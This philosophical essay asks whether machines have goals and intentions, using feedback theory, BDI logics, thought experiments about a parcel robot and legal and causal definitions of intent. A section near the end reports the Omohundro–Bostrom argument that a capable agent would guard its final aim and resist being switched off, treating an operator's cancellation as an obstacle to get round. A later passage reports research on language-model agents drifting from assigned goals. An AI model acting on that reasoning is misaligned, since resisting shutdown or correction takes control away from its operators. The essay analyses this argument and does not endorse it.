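The 1943 essay attracted more attention after Wiener published *Cybernetics* (1948), a book on control and communication in animals and machines. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out that, under the essay's definition, a perfectly still object exhibits "behaviour" if other things are moving around it. He also complained that the essay never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship.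 If that is all it means, the essay's definition of a goal excludes very little. A firework supplies its own energy, and when it lands in a pond it has a definite spatial relationship to the pond, but nobody would call the pond its goal.

He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. In a second paper that year, he explained purpose in terms of an agent's desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them.

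The feedback theory also has difficulty with goals that do not exist. If an operator sends the robot to room 13 in a hotel that has no room 13, there is no door for the robot to reach a correlation with or receive a signal from. Yet it may go up and down the corridor checking numbers, much as a new porter would. A defender of feedback can reply that the signal need not come from the goal, because the robot compares each door number with the one in its memory and keeps moving when they do not match. This seems right, but it changes the theory by making the robot's goal depend on something the robot stores. An observer can no longer be sure of identifying the goal from the robot's movements and surroundings alone.

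In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's many objections to the earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a passage from their reply about a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being is driving it or mechanical sense organs and controls are guiding it. According to Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, they also pointed out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent victims even though its designer did not intend this.

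The weapon example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine's goal must be its maker's. The car example is less decisive. Whether anyone is driving may make no difference to predicting the car's path, at least for the next hundred metres. But a human driver may have planned the attack last week, and may brake when she sees that the man is a stranger. Someone who doubts that machines have intentions can accept every claim about the car's path and still ask whether the mechanical controls do anything like this.

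### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later tried to describe purposeful behaviour more exactly, using two features, plasticity and persistence. As Tugby defines them, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate, and the system only has to cope with disturbances within a certain range.

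A falcon hunting over a field has both features. Wherever it starts, it flies towards prey, and it adjusts its course if the prey moves. The parcel robot has them too, since it can start from the front desk or the car park and takes the ramp when the lift is out of order.

In these theories, a system's goal does not depend on its past. A robot that avoids obstacles on its way to room 12 would have the same goal whether it was built in a factory or came together by accident in a scrapyard. History matters much more in Butlin's theory, which implies that the scrapyard robot would not yet be an agent.

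Plasticity and persistence may also be too easy to have. A ball in a bowl has both, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if nudged. Some theorists add conditions about the mechanism, which might exclude the ball. If someone disconnects a heating system's sensor from its heater, the room gets cold and nothing compensates. The ball has no such part to disconnect, because the slope brings it back.

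### The cat at the mousehole

Plasticity, as defined, requires the system to achieve the outcome. This raises the problem of failure, which is the difficulty of saying what goal a system has when it doesn't reach that goal. Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories, because they let an observer ascribe a goal only after seeing systems of that kind succeed. The overshooting machine never hits the light. If all machines of its type overshoot, then on such a theory it has no goal and can't be described as failing.

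Israel Scheffler showed that if we drop the requirement of success, there may be no outcome to show which goal a system has, and the same behaviour is compatible with any number of goals. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, we would say that it is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching fits the hypothesis that it is after a bird just as well.

Braithwaite and Nagel wanted to explain purpose without presupposing it, so they could not say that the cat's intention determines its goal, or that a machine's goal comes from its designer's intentions. These answers also do not help us decide whether a machine has intentions of its own, since the first assumes that we can already recognise intentions and the second attributes the goal to the designer.

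### What the cat would have done

The usual repair is to say that the cat is after a mouse if, had one appeared, the cat would have caught it, chasing it if necessary. This condition doesn't require the cat to actually catch a mouse, and it doesn't mention intentions.

Tugby argues that the repair runs into problems philosophers already face in defining dispositions, such as fragility or solubility. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a device that cuts off the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, suppose a cat is crouching to catch a mouse, but its owner would put down some salmon, which the cat prefers, as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat is there to catch a mouse, but if one appeared, the cat would lose interest in it and not catch it.

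Nissen gave two similar human examples years before Martin. One man has the goal of unlocking a door but would change his mind if the lock looked intimidating. Another means to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle at once, which is an execution failure. Both men have a goal, though neither would persist. The examples also show that a person can intend something without being at all tenacious about it.

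To deal with Martin's wire, David Lewis suggested asking what would happen if the relevant internal properties stayed the same for long enough. For the cat, this means supposing that its state of mind does not change when the mouse appears, so the salmon no longer matters. But interference can also come from outside and leave the internal properties unchanged. Boron rods stop a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without altering the uranium's disposition to produce one. Similarly, unusual shadows might disorientate a bird of prey every time it dives, so that it catches nothing even though its internal state is just as it should be.

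A system can also reliably bring about something that is not its goal. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses and only wounds its victims. Every test would suggest that it aims to wound, although it aims to kill. Scheffler's cat would also go after a bowl of cream if someone put one within reach, but it isn't crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

Andrew Woodfield considered adding that the behaviour would have reached its goal if there had been no obstacles. If "obstacle" means anything that would prevent the outcome, this condition is trivial, because any outcome would occur unless something prevented it. Listing every obstacle instead would be an endless task. Another proposal, from work on dispositions, is to count how often the outcome would occur across a suitable range of cases. This allows for occasional exceptions, such as the plate of salmon, but it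 doesn't help with the overshooting machine, which would miss in nearly every case.

### Goals as powers

Tugby does not claim to have proved that no such definition could work. He suggests taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, one that explains what they would do rather than consisting in the fact that they would do it. He models this on the view that dispositions are irreducible powers. Salt in a sealed jar has the power to dissolve in water even if it never meets any, and on this view that power is by its nature directed at dissolving. A goal would be what a complex system's power is directed at, provided that the power is plastic and persistent. A system could then have a goal and fail to reach it, since many powers never produce what they are directed at.

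The proposal covers machines as well as organisms, so it does not help the sceptic. It also allows goal-directedness to come in degrees, and Tugby notes that almost every power would qualify if the threshold were low enough. Salt's power to dissolve could then count as goal-directed, but nobody would infer that salt intends to dissolve.

The theory is less helpful for identifying which goal a particular failing system has. The overshooting machine might have a power to hit the light that something always blocks, or a power to swing from side to side that it exercises perfectly. We cannot work out which power the machine has just from the claim that one of them is real. Tugby also leaves open whether the theory can allow for impossible goals. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the theory to explain intention, because Hobbes intended to square the circle, which nothing has the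 power to do.

### Beer's maxim

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, took the opposite approach and held that the purpose of a system is what it does, and that there is no point in claiming its purpose is something it constantly fails to do. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) he complains about a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage could fix the old ones. He guessed that the system served the company by keeping down the money tied up in parts, but for him as a customer it was a system for not supplying them.

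The maxim is useful against an organisation that professes one purpose and for years serves another. It works badly for the patient with the glass, who spills the water every time although spilling it is not his purpose. Beer wrote of what a system "constantly" fails to do, so the maxim allows occasional failure and avoids the worst of Korsgaard's objection to inferring ends from behaviour. But under the maxim, a system that had failed from the beginning would have no purpose to fall short of. Beer accepted that it is observers who attribute purposes to systems, and his maxim is better understood as advice to those observers than as a theory of what a machine itself is directed at.

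When a system keeps failing, other evidence can show its goal better than its results do. The overshooting robot always swings back towards the door. If someone changes the destination to room 14, the swings centre on room 14, and if an engineer lowers *k* to 0.5, the robot stops where it should. We would not expect any of this if its goal were to swing.

An observer can also test for the cat's goal before any mouse appears. If the cat walks away when someone blocks the hole, but stays when someone removes the cream from the kitchen, then its crouching depends on the prospect of a mouse, not cream. The cat would pursue cream if it saw some, but that would be a new pursuit. These tests can mislead, for example if the cat leaves the blocked hole only because its owner has arrived with salmon. Such exceptions would refute a definition of the cat's goal based on these tests, but the tests can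 still serve as evidence if they are right in most cases.

### The robot that shoots at blue

The robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* fails in a different way. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the area with its camera, fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough, and moves on. If a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot fires at the hologram on every visit and never at the projector. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things look blue, the robot does nothing to prevent the change or allow for it, and starts destroying yellow things.

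The essay then supposes that the robot has human-level intelligence in a side module that doesn't control the laser. This module can understand what a hologram is, or notice that the colours are inverted, but the robot keeps firing as before. The essay concludes that the robot was never minimising anything. The goal belonged to whoever built it, and the robot just carries out its program.

The lens by itself doesn't prove this. Persistence only requires a system to compensate for disturbances within a certain range, and every system has limits. If someone holds a candle near a thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, but it would be odd to conclude that the thermostat had never been regulating the room. One commenter on the essay similarly argued that the robot is a control system, because it fires when there is something blue, firing normally removes the blue, and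 the robot then stops firing.

No goal predicts the blue-shooting robot's behaviour better than its program does. If its goal were to have less blue in the world, we would expect it to deal with the projector eventually. If its goal were to have less blue in its camera image, it could cover the camera. It does neither, and it never checks whether a shot has worked. When it fires again at something it missed, it responds just as it would if it were seeing the object for the first time. The overshooting robot, by contrast, changes the direction and size of its movements as the gap changes. So there is reason to say that the overshooting robot has a goal it never reaches, and much less reason to say that the blue-shooting robot has a goal, even if it has destroyed hundreds of blue objects.

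### Shivering and intending

Correcting errors is therefore good evidence of a goal, and can be even in a system that always fails. It is less closely connected to intention, since someone who throws a dart intends to hit the board but can't alter the dart's flight after she lets go.

People also correct errors without intending to. In cold weather the human body shivers, which helps to keep its core temperature at about 37 degrees. The body maintains this temperature in many environments and against many disturbances, so by the standards of Braithwaite and Nagel it is a clear example of a goal-directed system. But a woman shivering at a bus stop does not intend to keep her temperature at 37 degrees, and may never have heard of the figure. We deny that she intends this even though she is capable of intending things, so our denial does not come from prejudice against machines.

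Shivering is a response to the cold she is in now. Unlike a decision to take the Friday train, it doesn't lead her to look for means or rule out other plans.

The controller that keeps the parcel robot in the middle of the corridor is much more like the shivering than like the decision to take the train. It may correct the steering hundreds of times between the lift and room 12, but it has no information about the parcel and would steer just as accurately if the parcel were on the floor behind it. If anything in the robot amounts to an intention to deliver the parcel, it must involve the planner that chose the corridor.

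## How planning systems change intermediate goals and keep a final aim

The planner first chose the lift, then switched to the corridor when the robot found the lift out of order. This switch is the main reply to the claim in line 3 that a machine cannot change its mind. At every point the robot did only what its construction determined.

A sceptic may doubt that this was a change of mind. Perhaps the robot was never committed to taking the lift. Or perhaps a new route is too small a change to count, because the robot never reconsidered whether to deliver the parcel.

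### Reducing differences

Programs have been replacing one intermediate goal with another since 1957, when Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, which uses a method called means-ends analysis. Marvin Minsky describes a simplified version in *Intentions and Goals*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*. The program compares descriptions of the present situation and the situation it is supposed to bring about, and lists the differences. It takes the most serious difference and applies a technique that tends to reduce differences of that kind. Each difference it has to remove becomes an intermediate goal. If a step makes things worse, the program goes back and tries another technique.

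When the parcel robot is at the front desk, the most serious difference between its current situation and its goal is that the parcel is one floor too low. Its planner has two ways to correct this, the lift and the ramp, and the lift is faster.

| | Plan at the front desk | Plan at the broken lift |
|---|---|---|
| Final aim | Parcel in room 12 | Parcel in room 12 |
| Most serious difference | Parcel is one floor too low | Parcel is one floor too low |
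| Technique | Ride the lift | Drive up the ramp |
| Intermediate goals | Reach the lift, ride up, find the door | Reach the foot of the ramp, drive up, find the door |

The robot was going to the lift only to get upstairs. Once it detected that the lift wouldn't take it there, that goal no longer served a purpose, but the parcel was still on the wrong floor and the planner had another technique to try.

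A program that only reduced differences might get stuck here. If the ramp starts at the far end of the lobby, the robot has to move away from room 12 to reach it. Minsky notes that his simplified program cannot plan several steps ahead, so it can't choose a step that brings a loss now but a larger gain later. The parcel robot therefore needs a search like the one in Yudkowsky's planning program, which can determine that the ramp leads upstairs before the robot moves.

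Minsky had already discussed these programs, which he calls difference-engines, in *The Society of Mind*. In the section *Intentions*, he considers Builder, a program that stacks blocks into towers. If someone knocks the tower down, Builder rebuilds it, and if someone takes its blocks, it takes them back. Minsky says this persistence isn't enough for Builder to want a tower. Builder would also have to contain something like a description of a tower, but it only finds blocks and puts them on other blocks.

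He then says that it is futile to ask whether a difference-engine "really" wants anything, because one can predict a rolling ball's path perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine that reduces its own energy. But this seems too dismissive, since the robot differs from the ball however an observer describes them. The robot's memory contains a destination, which its planner uses, whereas the ball contains no description of a low-energy state.

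*Difference-Engines*, the section just before it, gives another sign that a system has a goal. The system seems to treat whatever it meets as something to exploit, avoid or ignore, as though it were concerned with something that doesn't exist yet. The parcel robot uses a working lift to get upstairs and ignores a broken one because of a delivery that hasn't happened yet.

An agent can also give up a route that is still open. In *Intentions and Goals*, Joan is in Boston and has to present a proposal in New York the next day. She plans to drive to the airport and fly. Then she thinks through the trip and sees how much time she would lose parking and waiting in the security line. The train takes four hours, but she can work on it and it stops near her destination, so she decides to take it, though nothing has stopped her from flying. A planner could do the same if it compared whole journeys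 and kept comparing them after it had picked one.

### Being committed to the lift

A navigation program may calculate the best route from scratch after every turn. If the new route differs from the last one, it would be odd to say that the program changed its mind, because it never settled on the earlier route. If the parcel robot works this way, the broken lift is a poor example for the defender of machines.

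To answer this, one has to say what it is for a machine to settle on something. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, try to do so by stating the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. In symbols, an agent *x* has *p* as a persistent goal when

GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*))

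Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □ means "always, from now on" (it meant "it is provable" in the proof about the five-dollar bill). The formula has three parts.

1. The agent has the goal that *p*, which is false now, will be true later.
2. The agent believes that *p* is not true yet.
3. Before the agent stops having this goal, it comes to believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

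The third part makes the goal a commitment. The navigation program fails this condition because it will drop a route as soon as another looks slightly better. A robot meets it if it keeps heading for the lift until it has ridden the lift or concluded that it never will.

But the definition is too strict for the broken lift. An engineer might repair the lift tomorrow, so a robot with a persistent goal of riding it would wait in the lobby. Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker commitment, which the agent may also drop when it believes that a specified condition holds. The robot could be committed to riding the lift unless the lift stops being a practical way of getting the parcel upstairs. With this commitment, it would ignore small differences in travel time but still leave when it saw the notice on the door.

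On this account, the robot does change its mind. It had a goal that it would have kept despite minor temptations, and it dropped that goal for a reason relevant to the goal's purpose. Anyone who insists that the robot had no real commitment must explain what Joan's commitment to flying had that the robot's lacked.

All of these conditions concern the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. The robot whose map has two doors swapped leaves the parcel in the wrong room and drops the goal because it believes it has achieved it. The robot has failed, even though it met every condition for dropping the goal.

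The definition also doesn't require the agent to think that it might fail. The agent only has to believe that *p* is not true yet, which it can do even if it is certain of success. This requirement does rule out logical truths as persistent goals, because no consistent agent can believe that a statement such as "the parcel is in room 12 or it isn't" is not true yet.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

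Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, let designers choose how strong an agent's commitment is. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention. They represent the future as a branching tree. The agent can choose among some branches, while the environment determines which outcome an action has. The agent intends whatever is true in all the futures it has committed to trying to bring about.

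A logical truth holds in every future, so the agent intends every logical truth, including that the parcel will either arrive or not. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this problem, which most theories of this type share, and mention a way to partly avoid it. Anyone who thinks an intention must at least have some conceivable way of going unfulfilled has a reason to treat their operator as a model of intention that fails in extreme cases like this one.

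They define three strategies that differ in when the agent may drop an intention. Under all three, the agent drops it once it believes that it has succeeded. The table applies the strategies to two changes, assuming that the delivery is no longer one of the robot's goals when the operator cancels the job.

| Strategy | May also give up when | Builders remove the lift for good | Operator cancels the delivery |
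|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Never | Still intends to ride the lift | Still intends to deliver |
| Single-minded | It no longer believes success is possible | Gives up the lift | Still intends to deliver |
| Open-minded | It no longer has the outcome as a goal | Gives up the lift | Gives up the delivery |

The open-minded robot gives up the lift because, in this theory, an agent can have as goals only outcomes that it believes are achievable.

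An agent can use one strategy for ends and another for means. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It can change its aim, but once it has chosen a means, it doesn't reconsider that choice while it believes the means can still work. Joan is more flexible about means, because she gave up a flight she could have taken.

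The sceptic's picture of a machine that can't change its mind once started fits only the blind strategy. A robot built to be open-minded follows its construction just as closely, and that construction makes it stop when the operator cancels. A machine's construction can dictate that it responds to what it learns, so line 3 is wrong about changes of mind for the same reason it was wrong about failure.

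Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only once it believes it has succeeded, so it follows that it will eventually believe this. But a real robot that was blindly committed to reaching a room that doesn't exist would search until its battery died. The theorem doesn't apply to such a robot, because the robot doesn't satisfy the assumptions. Rao and Georgeff complain that the proof never uses the premise that agents act on their intentions. They add that an agent's belief that it has succeeded guarantees success only if the agent is what they call competent, meaning that its beliefs are true, and that real agents often can't meet this standard.

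Their theory labels each branch of the tree according to whether the agent's action succeeded or failed, and it separates a failed action from one that was never attempted. In their example, a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries leave the world in three different conditions, and the one who failed may have to make new plans. The dropped parcel is like the failed robbery because the robot must now deal with a parcel on the corridor floor, which it would not have had to do if it had stayed at the desk.

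Under another of their axioms, an agent that intends a single basic action now will attempt it now, though its success depends on its surroundings. The axiom implies that the man who lies in bed after his alarm does not intend to get up, which is the view Asarnow argues against. It may suit machines better than people, because when a planner sends a command to the wheels, ordinarily only a fault stops the robot from trying to move.

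Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, objects that logics of this kind use everyday words such as "intention" to mean much less than people usually mean by them. If a friend tells you she plans to walk to the bakery, you can predict that she will care about rain and about how much she can carry. A system that satisfies the axioms might have no such connection between its plans and what it pays attention to.

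Bridewell nevertheless says people expect someone with an intention to find another way when the first one fails. A driver who finds her usual road blocked should look for a new one. A robot that can't open a door might learn a new skill, make a tool, ask somebody nearby for help, or change its plan. Bridewell draws on Elisabeth Pacherie's theory that intentions come at three levels. Somebody who wants a pen from her desk has a general intention to get one, a more specific intention to take a particular pen, and an intention that guides the movement of her hand. If she fails to grab the pen, she may move her hand differently, choose another pen, or reconsider whether to get one at all.

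The parcel robot can make similar corrections at different levels. It can tighten its grip when the parcel starts to slip, without changing its route, and it can change its route when the lift is closed, without changing its destination. Switching from the lift to the ramp changes everything the robot does for the next few minutes and makes other plans pointless, such as signalling ahead for the lift, so the objection that the robot only ever changes "details" is too simple.

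### How often to think again

Bratman's point that intentions should resist reconsideration doesn't settle how strongly they should resist it. Suppose the robot crosses the lobby in 60 one-second steps and takes half a second to check its plan. Checking after every step adds 30 seconds to each crossing. Suppose also that checking saves 120 seconds whenever the lift is closed, because the robot notices early. Checking after every step then saves time on average only if the lift is closed on more than a quarter of trips, since a quarter of 120 seconds is 30 seconds.

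In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and vanish while it works. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When it changed fast, the cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or a new one had appeared.

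When its surroundings rarely change, a machine does better to stick to its plans than to keep reconsidering them, and so would a person in the same position. Sticking to a plan is therefore not a sign that a machine is only a mechanism, though sceptics sometimes treat it as one. Engineers would not bring a machine closer to having intentions by making it reconsider constantly, since at the limit it would be like the navigation program, which never settles on anything.

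### Two players with the same moves

Watching a system succeed doesn't always reveal whether it would revise its plans. In his 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the rules to work through the possible continuations from the current board, assuming its opponent will reply as well as possible, and picks the best move. The other looks up its move in a table that lists, for every position, the move the first program would choose.

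Neither program ever loses, since perfect play in noughts and crosses guarantees at least a draw. Their records are identical and will stay so unless the rules change. Suppose somebody reverses the rules so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The searcher takes the new rules into account and plays as well as before. The table keeps producing moves that were good under the old rules, and almost anyone can beat it. Shah concludes that the searcher, unlike the table, looks as though it is trying to win.

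The example counts against the idea that an agent must really be able to fail in order to have an intention. Apart from power cuts and broken parts, neither the searcher nor the table can lose the ordinary game, yet if anything here is trying to avoid defeat, the searcher is. So the two differ in what they would do if circumstances changed, not in whether they can fail at the present task.

The comparison slightly favors the searcher, because it can read the rules and the table can't. A searcher with the old winning condition written into its code would also lose the reversed game. It would keep trying to get three in a row, much as the CoinRun agent ran expertly past the coin. It would play badly by the new rules, but its search would still be directed at something. Showing this requires changing something the searcher can detect, for instance by blocking a square. If the searcher represents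 the square as blocked, it will find another way to get three in a row, whereas the table will still suggest that square whenever it was the best move before.

*three levels of motivation* reaches the opposite conclusion about a player of the second sort. Its example is a program called Tiffany, whose maker recorded his own response to every position and wrote those responses into the code. The essay argues that if Tiffany plays well enough, the best description of her is still that she is optimising her play. If we judge the description only by how well it predicts her moves, it is reasonable as long as nobody changes the game. But anyone who accepts it would also expect Tiffany to adapt if the rules were reversed, and she would not. The description works under the original rules because her maker wanted to play well and she repeats his responses.

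A reader of Shah's essay made a similar point in the comments, that some goal must have been involved in creating the table. Shah agreed, and replied that the goal need not be inside the system. The standard here is clearly the designer's, not the system's. If the person who filled in the table made a slip, the bad move is that person's mistake, which the table only reproduces.

A system can search without having a goal. Shah mentions an agent that examines its possible actions and selects those whose names begin with the letter A. This agent isn't trying to bring anything about. Conversely, people pursue goals without having a single goal written into their brains that they use to rank every action. A search is good evidence of a goal when the system compares options by what they would lead to.

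### A final aim that comes from outside

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the robot can change only its means. It may choose between the lift and the ramp, but engineers or operators gave it its final aim, and it can't assess whether the parcel is worth delivering. On this view, an agent that can't reconsider its final aim has no intentions of its own, however cleverly it chooses its means.

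Aristotle thought that people normally deliberate with a fixed end in mind. "We deliberate not about ends, but about means", he says in a passage that Minsky quotes. A doctor takes it for granted that she will try to heal her patients and considers how to do it, and if there are several ways, which is best. She then asks how to bring that about, and so on until she reaches something she can do at once. The planner works backward in the same way, from room 12 to a first turn of the wheels.

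Minsky adds that people didn't choose to have goals. In his view, they have goals because their brains evolved that way, and people without goals could not compete. If a final aim has to come entirely from the agent, it is doubtful whether anybody has one. So the sceptic makes a stronger objection by saying that the robot can't revise its aim than by saying that it didn't invent it.

A doctor can revise her final aim. When she wonders whether to go on practising medicine, she asks what a medical career does for her family, her health or the people she could help in some other way. Healing was her final aim only within her work, and it becomes one option among others once she asks this wider question. The parcel robot has no wider question to ask, but the man obsessed with revenge never asks one either, and he still intends to take revenge.

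Some philosophers think Aristotle's remark, taken at face value, leaves out a large part of deliberation. Aurel Kolnai argued that people do deliberate about ends. David Wiggins pointed out that Aristotle's Greek speaks of "what is towards the end", which can cover working out what an end consists in as well as finding the means to it. Henry Richardson later developed a theory of how people revise their ends by making them more specific. Someone who wants a good holiday, for example, spends much of her thinking on what would count as a good holiday for her this year, because she doesn't start out knowing exactly what she wants.

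A simple parcel robot can't do this, because "room 12" leaves it nothing to interpret. But suppose the operator tells a more capable robot to get the parcel to the guest in room 12, and the robot meets her in the lobby with her suitcase. It could carry the parcel up to the empty room or hand it to her. If it works out that the operator wanted her to have the parcel, and hands it over, it has made its aim more specific in the way these philosophers describe. A sceptic may object that the robot was only serving the operator's purpose, but the same would be true of a good human porter.

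### Why an agent might protect its final aim

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable planner would not change its final aim even if it could, and Nick Bostrom later developed the argument. An agent that chooses by comparing outcomes has to compare them by its current aims. Adopting a new final aim would usually serve the current one badly, so the agent would reject that option.

Suppose a robot's only aim is to deliver parcels, and it expects to deliver 20 a day. An engineer offers to change its aim to watering the plants, after which it would deliver no parcels. The robot judges the offer by how many parcels it would deliver, so keeping its current aim scores higher. The altered robot would value watering the plants, but that doesn't affect the comparison, which counts only parcels.

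Shah's essay repeats a well-known line: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no wish to survive, because it can't fetch the coffee while it is off.

These arguments apply only to an agent that can foresee the effects of changing its aims and that cares about outcomes in this single-minded way. They also depend on what the aim is. If the parcel robot's final aim is to do whatever the operator currently wants, stopping when the operator cancels serves that aim, and the robot gives up only an intermediate goal. If its final aim is to get the parcel to room 12, the cancellation is an obstacle, like the broken lift, and a sufficiently capable robot would look for a way round it. Nobody could tell from ordinary deliveries which of these aims the robot had.

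The argument is awkward for the sceptic about machine intention. If an agent must be able to reconsider its final aim in order to intend anything, then a planner that protected its aim with great foresight would intend nothing. It would start to have intentions if it became a little more careless about its own future, which seems backwards.

### Retraining and drift

Engineers can change a machine's aim by retraining the system or by editing the destination in a robot's memory while it is switched off. The defender can't count either as the machine changing its mind, because a change of mind is something the agent does. If a surgeon altered a patient's brain while she slept so that she no longer wanted to visit Rome, she would wake up without the intention, but we wouldn't say that she had changed her mind about the trip.

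It seems to matter whether a new aim comes about through what the agent already believes and pursues. When an operator cancels a delivery, an open-minded robot drops it because of how it interprets the operator's message. When a technician overwrites the memory entry, the robot's beliefs and goals play no part. Retraining is usually closer to overwriting, although the distinction is not sharp. Upbringing changes a child's aims gradually through reward and disapproval, and the child can't argue with much of it either. A system that kept learning from the results of its own deliveries, and came to avoid a corridor where it often dropped parcels, would fall in between.

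Agents built on language models can also drift from an aim without being retrained. Such an agent usually gets its aim as a written instruction at the start of a task, and everything that happens afterwards is added to the text it works from. Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then put them under pressure from competing objectives during long tasks. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments such models process) in the hardest setting. The models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how far current agents drift.

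These results are evidence against the premise that a machine's final aim is fixed. In a language-model agent, the instruction can lose influence over what the agent does even though its wording stays unchanged in the text. But drift, like retraining, is a poor example of a machine changing its mind. Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the text got longer, which suggests that the agents often just continued what they had been doing. Similarly, a person might go upstairs to fetch her glasses, start tidying a drawer, and come down an hour later without them. She never decided against fetching the glasses, and if someone reminded her, she would probably say that she still meant to.

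A reminder is also a useful test for a machine. If an agent returns to its assigned aim when someone repeats the instruction, it had probably lost track of the aim. If it answers that it stopped because the client's circumstances had changed, and it resumes when it learns that they have changed back, there is much stronger evidence that it dropped the aim for a reason. Its answer alone would not settle this, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for something it did out of habit, but its behavior after the supposed reason disappears is better evidence.

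## How formal tests of intention compare what happened with what could have happened

One way to compare what a system did with what it would have done is to remove a supposed reason and see whether the behaviour stops. Several formal definitions of intention rely on comparisons of this kind. Each has to state which alternatives an agent needs before it can intend something. If intending required a real possibility of failure, one would expect to find that requirement in these definitions.

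### What the law looks for

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives four conditions under which an agent directly intends a result by performing an action. The conditions come from criminal law, mostly English.

1. The agent could have chosen a different action.
2. The agent is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By the agent's own estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
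4. The agent aims at the result, or there was another action that, by the agent's own estimate, was less likely to cause it.

The first condition requires a choice of actions, which is different from a chance of failing. The third sets no minimum probability of success. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. English law allows a court to convict someone of attempting an impossible crime, such as murdering a person who is already dead.

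The definition sets no maximum either, and for what lawyers call oblique intent, the prosecution has to prove near-certainty. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb goes off. Judges in England and Wales tell jurors that they may infer intent in such a case only if death was a virtual certainty and the defendant realised this. "Intent" here covers more than a commitment to bring something about, so the rule does not refute the sceptic, but it would be a strange rule if certainty counted against intention.

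For Ashton, an agent does not intend a result it could not have avoided. Suppose a fire traps a man and a child at the top of a tall building. The child will probably die from the fall if the man throws it out, and from the fumes if he doesn't. The man does not intend the death, because nothing he could do would make it less likely. If the building is low enough for the child to have some chance of surviving the fall, but the man leaves the child in the fire, the fourth condition no longer rules out intent.

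The second half of that condition is too broad, though. The parcel robot's wheels scuff the floor on the way to room 12, and staying at the front desk would have been less likely to cause scuffs, so the robot would directly intend them. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do when they can't know what the defendant was thinking, but acknowledges that an autonomous car using the same test to avoid intending harm might never leave the garage. To separate aims from side effects, a definition has to take into account what the agent would have done if the result had not depended on its action.

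### Comparing an act with its alternatives

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using a causal model. Such a model consists of variables and equations that specify how some variables depend on others, so one can calculate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. The definitions assume that the agent tries to maximize expected utility.

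An agent intended an act it performed if at least two acts were possible and no alternative had a higher expected utility for the agent. An epileptic seizure is not intended under this definition because the person having it has no other possible act. If someone obeys an order at gunpoint, whether they intended to obey depends on whether the modeller counts refusing as a possible act.

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had that outcome been settled regardless of what it did. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway and Rufus were not. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

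If Louis wants both Sibella and Rufus dead, the rough idea gives the wrong answer. He would plant the bomb to kill Sibella even if Rufus was sure to die anyway, and to kill Rufus even if Sibella was sure to die anyway, so he would seem to intend neither death. The exact definition therefore uses sets of variables. An agent intends to affect some variables by doing *a* if they belong to a set *O* that meets two conditions.

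1. If the variables in *O* took the values that *a* would give them, some alternative act would have at least as high an expected utility as *a*.
2. No smaller part of *O* meets the first condition.

When Louis wants both deaths, *O* contains both, and he intends each. The alternatives come from a "reference set" of acts that the modeller chooses.

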